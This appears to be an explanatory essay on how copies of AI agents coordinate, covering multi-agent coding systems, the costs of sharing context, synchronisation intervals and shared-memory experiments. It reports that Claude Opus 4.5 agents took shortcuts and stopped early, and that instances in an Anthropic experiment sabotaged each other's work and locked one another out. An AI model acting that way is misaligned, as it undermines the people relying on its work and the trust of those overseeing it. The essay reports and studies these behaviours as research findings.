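But mistaken beliefs may explain part of o3's behaviour. One copy planned to wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders always kept the information they sent. Giving o3 a short explanation of the best policy, without changing the payments, increased its output by 83%. This advice would have given an agent that cared only about its own revenue no reason to share more, though the agent could still have improved its own requests.

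The experiment tested models from 2025 and didn't include their successors. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro acted much as a team would, but copies of o3 did not, so for these models a common goal needs to be checked model by model rather than assumed from shared weights.

### Large teams of coding agents

Companies that run many coding agents have met some of the same problems. Walden Yan, chief product officer of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 that most people should not build systems of several agents, because agents working in parallel make implicit choices, for example about style or how to handle unusual cases (Cognition, 2026). An agent may not treat such a choice as a decision and so may not mention it. Another agent can then unknowingly make a conflicting choice.

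The company Cursor first tried to coordinate its agents as equals. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, then claimed a task. A lock prevented two agents from changing the file at once. But agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them got only as much done as two or three normally would. Without locks, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, because no agent was responsible for them.

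These agents' main problems were that they lacked a good rule for dividing the work and didn't reliably follow the rule they had. Different beliefs were a smaller problem because the agents could see what the others were doing.

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers each completed one task without coordinating with other workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents built a web browser this way in about a week, writing more than a million lines of code with few conflicting edits. Lin also found that GPT-5.2 kept to its instructions over long periods, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

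Carlini's 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 also succeeded once a new test gave them different bugs to work on. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost about $20,000 in total. According to Carlini, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large sets of tests. Better models clearly helped, but the instances also needed the new test.

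Both reports come from people who built the systems, and neither compares the team with a single agent given the same budget. The reports show that large teams of agents can complete ambitious projects, but not how much work the agents wasted through poor coordination.

By April 2026, Cognition had itself begun using multiple agents in some ways. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes Cognition's approach, in which only one agent at a time writes code while others advise. For example, a separate agent reviews the code, or a small, fast model consults a larger one about difficult problems. This lets several agents contribute information without making conflicting edits.

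## Keeping copies' beliefs together and what it costs

Cognition's rule that only one agent writes code prevents conflicting edits, but it stops copies from writing in parallel. Developers who want many copies to write at once have to keep their beliefs similar or make those beliefs matter less. The copies can share all their evidence, share only summaries or probabilities, restart from a common state, or follow rules fixed in advance.

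Suppose 100 copies work on one project, and each produces 50,000 tokens an hour. The table shows how much the copies would have to read if they shared information every hour. The sizes of the summaries, probabilities and common record are assumptions.

| What each copy reads | Tokens per copy | Tokens for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the other 99 write | 4.95 million | 495 million |
| A 2,000-token summary from each of the others | 198,000 | 19.8 million |
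| A 10-token probability from each of the others | 990 | 99,000 |
| One common record of 20,000 tokens | 20,000 | 2 million |

### Sharing everything

*Why Cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) recommends that an agent working on part of a task should see everything the main agent saw, including its full history of actions. This brings copies closest to the pooled posterior, because no copy has to guess which of its facts will matter to another.

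The drawback is the amount of reading. At about 5 million tokens an hour, a copy would fill a one-million-token context in 12 minutes. Carlini reports that 16 instances read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. If every instance had also read everything the other 15 wrote, they would have read another 2.1 billion in total. This extra reading grows with the square of the group's size, so 200 copies would do about four times as much of it as 100. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, each copy in a group of six spends as much on reading the others' work as on writing its own, and each copy in a group of 100 spends about 20 times as much.

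Agents also reread their own contexts. In one design that *PEEK* (2026) tested, every step sends the model the whole transcript again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens in 100 steps and 20 million in 200. In a test by *CTXAgent* (2026), the coding tool Claude Code gave the same answers with its default window as when its context could grow to 688,000 tokens, but it cost 53% more with the larger limit.

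Full sharing can also make a group less varied, because copies that have read the same things tend to try the same approach. *Learning to Share* (2026) proposes giving parallel teams of agents a common memory that passes on only selected information, so that they can reuse each other's results and still explore different approaches.

### Summaries, probabilities and a central reader

Summaries of 2,000 tokens reduce the reading by 96%. That length is realistic. *CTXAgent* let a model replace its own context with a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens whenever it finished a problem, and this cost around 30% less than Claude Code on long sessions. In a comparison with OpenAI's Codex, much longer summaries eliminated the savings.

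A summary leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant. In the price program, copy A might report that lookups are now faster without mentioning the cache, the one thing B needs to know about. Probabilities are even shorter than summaries, but they omit all the evidence.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured how much information is lost when agents decide for themselves what to pass on. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one of them showed that the other was better. After a discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost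 every time. The facts would have fitted in a few messages, so the groups failed because agents did not press their private facts or gave too little weight to the others'.

An agent that simply became more trusting would do better in the group discussions but worse in another of Anthropic's tests, where an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied often, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Full records help because a reader can check a claim against the evidence for it.

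A central hub reduces the number of messages. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that n agents need only n links to a hub, compared with n(n − 1) if each reports to every other. For 100 copies, that is 100 links instead of 9,900. But to get the full evidence, the hub still has to read 5 million tokens an hour, and anything it overlooks is lost to the whole group. A hub can still be worth having. Fortune (2025) reports a study by Google researchers in which agents under one coordinator did 80% better than a single agent at financial analysis, while agents without a coordinator did 57% better.

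### Restarting from a common state

A developer can end copies that have drifted and start new ones from the same record instead of correcting them. Cursor's system starts afresh after every cycle, and Lin writes that periodic fresh starts are still necessary to combat drift and "tunnel vision". In Squad, a system for teams of coding agents, short-lived agents work from a folder of files that outlasts them. Microsoft says the folder holds a file of shared decisions, an inbox where agents working in parallel can leave new decisions, and a separate history for each agent. These histories keep useful experience but can also carry an agent's drift into its next session.

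A restart loses everything that nobody wrote down. If a copy spends an hour learning that a certain test fails at random but records only the bugs it fixed, its successor has to learn this again. An error in the common record also misleads every new copy, whereas an error in one copy's context misleads only that copy.

New copies also need time to get oriented. *SquidAgent* (2026) calls this the re-exploration cost, and adds an alignment cost for making the copies' outputs fit together. It runs tasks in parallel only if the longest task plus these two costs is less than the sum of all the tasks. Suppose four tasks need 30,000, 20,000, 20,000 and 10,000 tokens. One agent doing them in turn needs 80,000 tokens, and the longest task needs 30,000, so running them in parallel is worthwhile if the two costs total less than 50,000. This rule favours speed over total token use, since the four copies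 together still use 80,000 tokens plus the two costs.

### Rules fixed in advance

Copies can also follow rules that work regardless of what each copy believes. *SquidAgent* writes a block of shared conventions before each set of parallel tasks. In the price program, a rule requiring every price change to go through the existing function would have kept prices correct even though B didn't know about A's cache.

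Under such a rule, the copies lose the benefit of what they learn. B's slow route had a utility of 7. If B instead reads the list of planned work and acts on it, there is an 80% chance that it sees no mention of a cache and writes directly, for an expected utility of 7.5, and a 20% chance that it sees one and takes the slow route. Its expected utility is then 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.4. The rule therefore lowers expected utility by 0.4, though it also removes a 20% chance of wrong prices.

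The rule looks better if B might misjudge its evidence. Suppose the list never mentions caches, but B still treats it as informative. B will then always write directly, which gives an expected utility of 6, 1 less than under the rule. Fixed rules are most useful where copies reason badly about their evidence, or where a single copy could do serious harm by acting alone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

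Assigning roles to agents doesn't always help. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, and assigning teams or naming a chief executive made little difference. Lin's group added an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, then removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

### How often to synchronise

Copies that share information from time to time have to decide how often to do it. As an illustration, suppose the copies lose nothing just after they synchronise, but their rate of loss then grows steadily, so that after s hours they are losing a × s dollars an hour. Synchronising costs c dollars and brings the rate of loss back to zero.

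1. Over an interval of t hours, the losses add up to at²/2, the area of a triangle with base t and height at.
2. Adding the cost of synchronising and dividing by t gives the average cost per hour, at/2 + c/t.
3. A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The slope of the sum is a/2 − c/t², which is zero when t² = 2c/a.
4. The best interval is therefore t = √(2c/a), and the average cost is then √(2ac).

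| Growth of losses, a | Cost of synchronising, c | Best interval | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 5 hours | 20 |
| 16 (drift four times as fast) | 50 | 2.5 hours | 40 |
| 4 | 12.50 (sharing four times as cheap) | 2.5 hours | 10 |

Faster drift and cheaper sharing both call for more frequent synchronising. Because of the square root, making drift four times faster or cutting the cost of sharing to a quarter only halves the best interval. The interval doesn't need to be exact. In the first row, halving or doubling it would raise the cost from 20 to 25 dollars an hour.

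Larger groups may have to synchronise less often. If every copy reads every other copy's work, going from 10 copies to 100 means 110 times as much reading at each synchronisation. If losses from differing beliefs grow only 10 times as fast, the best interval between synchronisations becomes about 3.3 times as long.

The formula fails if losses level off, as some of the research on drift suggests they might. If losses in the first row stopped growing at 15 dollars an hour, never synchronising would cost about that much in the long run, which is less than any regular schedule would cost.

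*MACRO-LLM* (2026) reports a task for eight agents in which consulting the language model far less often cut the cost per agent from $17.18 to $1.48, and the agents performed almost as well. The result concerns how often agents deliberate, not how often they share information, but it suggests that some tasks change slowly enough for long intervals between updates.

A fixed schedule also doesn't depend on what the copies are about to do. A copy that is going to delete an archive should check with the others first, even if they synchronised ten minutes ago.

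### An experiment with shared memory

A shared store of notes seems to avoid the question of timing, since a copy can look at it at any time. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether copies do look at one. Each run had four copies of one model and a store that the instructions described as a place to keep intermediate work. The copies were not told that others existed or could use the same store.

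Two of the copies needed each other's results. In one run, one copy had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another had to add those of 659838, which gives 39. Both then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The other two copies had separate problems that they could solve alone.

The instructions to the copies also included "check your workspace again before submitting". The table shows the number of runs, out of 50, in which both copies of GPT-6 Astra gave the right product. A second researcher had independently rebuilt the experiment from a written description.

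| Condition | Original version | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with the reminder | 49 | 47 |
| Shared store, without the reminder | 1 | 0 |
| Private stores, with the reminder | 0 | 0 |

The reminder mattered because every copy looked at the store on its first step, when it was still empty, and its partner usually saved a result one step later. With the reminder, 99 of the 100 copies in the original version looked again after their partner had written something, but none did without it. Copies were also less likely to save their results without the reminder. At least one of the pair did so in only 28 of the 50 runs, compared with all 50 before.

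Other models failed at an earlier step: they could use shared information but rarely saved any. The pair running Claude Sonnet 5 saved a result in only about a fifth of the runs, even with the reminder. But when Abrahamsson and colleagues put both partial results in the store beforehand, Sonnet's copies succeeded in 48 of 50 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had saved nothing in 100 earlier runs, succeeded in all 50.

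Sharing a store also let copies overwrite each other's notes. In one run, two copies with unrelated problems both saved an answer under the name "eighth_term". The first then read back the second's answer, 77, noticed it was wrong for its own problem, and submitted 52 instead. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own set of names and recording who wrote what.

Real teams of agents usually know they have partners, so they may look more often. The problems were also unusually easy to share, because the instructions named both halves of the calculation and the copies used those names for their notes. A copy on a large project might not know what to look for.

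### The case that copies will coordinate far better than people

The idea that AI systems could avoid the usual problems of cooperation predates language models. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, considers two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone working in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, and later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions.

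Copies with the same goals share one utility function, so they have nothing to bargain over and don't need contracts. Differences in what they know are the only cost of trade on Dai's list that still applies to them.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that future AIs could remove most of that difference too. Today the head of a large company relies on filtered reports and a few meetings. A central AI could instead send out copies of itself and reabsorb what they learned, through summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, or changes to its weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication" and no employees who pursue their own interests at the company's expense. The essay is openly speculative, and Patel gives it a 25% chance of being roughly right. It also considers an advantage of ordinary messages, which must be brief and so force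 the sender to work out what matters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a more formal case about firms in general. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather all the local knowledge that good decisions require. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI can write down much of this knowledge and process far more of it than a person can. In their model, a headquarters should own the assets of its local managers if

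λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value the manager could get alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever joint direction raises the value by more than 60%. But this holds only if local knowledge can move. If it can't, the managers should own the assets.

The formula concerns people's incentives to invest effort, which matter less for copies that share a goal. The claim that local knowledge can now travel "more or less costlessly" also applies to copies.

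### The case that the old problems remain

Anthropic disagrees on this point, writing that for agents, "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". Both claims can be true if one is about sending context and the other includes reading it. Storing and sending 5 million tokens costs almost nothing, but a copy has to read them before they affect what it does. Larger context windows would help, but the amount to read also grows if copies write more or there are more of them. Exchanging internal representations directly might avoid this problem, though nobody has shown it working across a large group of copies with different experiences.

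In Anthropic's game-building swarms, the agents' work was closely connected. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, the share of their changes that reached the finished program fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this drop mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

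A copy may also be unsure which other copies count as itself. In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit compares AI models to Pando, a grove in Utah whose thousands of genetically identical trees grow from one root system. The individual could be each tree or the whole grove, just as an AI individual could be a single conversation or every instance of the same model. A copy that sees itself as a single conversation has no special reason to treat the goals of a copy in another conversation as its own.

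*AI identity is not tied to its model* (2026) reports that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not particularly identify with their weights. An agent called Pith, which had moved from a Claude model to Kimi K2.5, described this as "waking up in a different body". A commenter replied that context changes which actions make sense to a model, not its underlying drives. The reply is partly persuasive, because what an agent writes about its identity on Moltbook may reveal little about how it would act in a team.

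Anthropic has better evidence that shared weights do not guarantee shared goals. It had three instances of one model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one instance locking the others out, or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. The instructions gave the instances conflicting goals, so the experiment is not evidence that copies with the same goals would fight, but it shows that a developer can create such a conflict by changing a single word in the instructions.

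The optimists are therefore right that shared goals remove the need to bargain and much of the reason for distrust. But they assume that the AIs do share goals and can absorb each other's experience, and present evidence supports neither assumption for copies in general.

### Coordinating well and coordinating better than people

Copies could coordinate badly and still do better than people. Anthropic notes that human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook facts that only one member has. An 85% success rate shows that Mythos 5's groups lose information, but not whether a human committee would lose more.

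Copies could also outperform an organisation without coordinating better. Suppose a team of copies wastes three quarters of its work but costs a tenth as much per hour as a team of people who waste nothing. It still gets 2.5 times as much done for the same money. Carlini thinks the compiler cost a fraction of what a human team would have cost, even though the instances duplicated some of each other's work.

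The comparison also depends on the type of work. Anthropic had 45 agents running Mythos Preview share a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 programs. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws found by the forum group were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Excluding those, the two methods seemed about equally efficient. When agents search for flaws, one agent's oversight doesn't undo another's success, so even a loosely organised group can do well.

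A fair test would give a team of people and a team of copies the same task, divide the same evidence among the members, and compare each team with a single member who had all the evidence. The drop in performance from the single member to the team would measure coordination separately from skill, speed and price.
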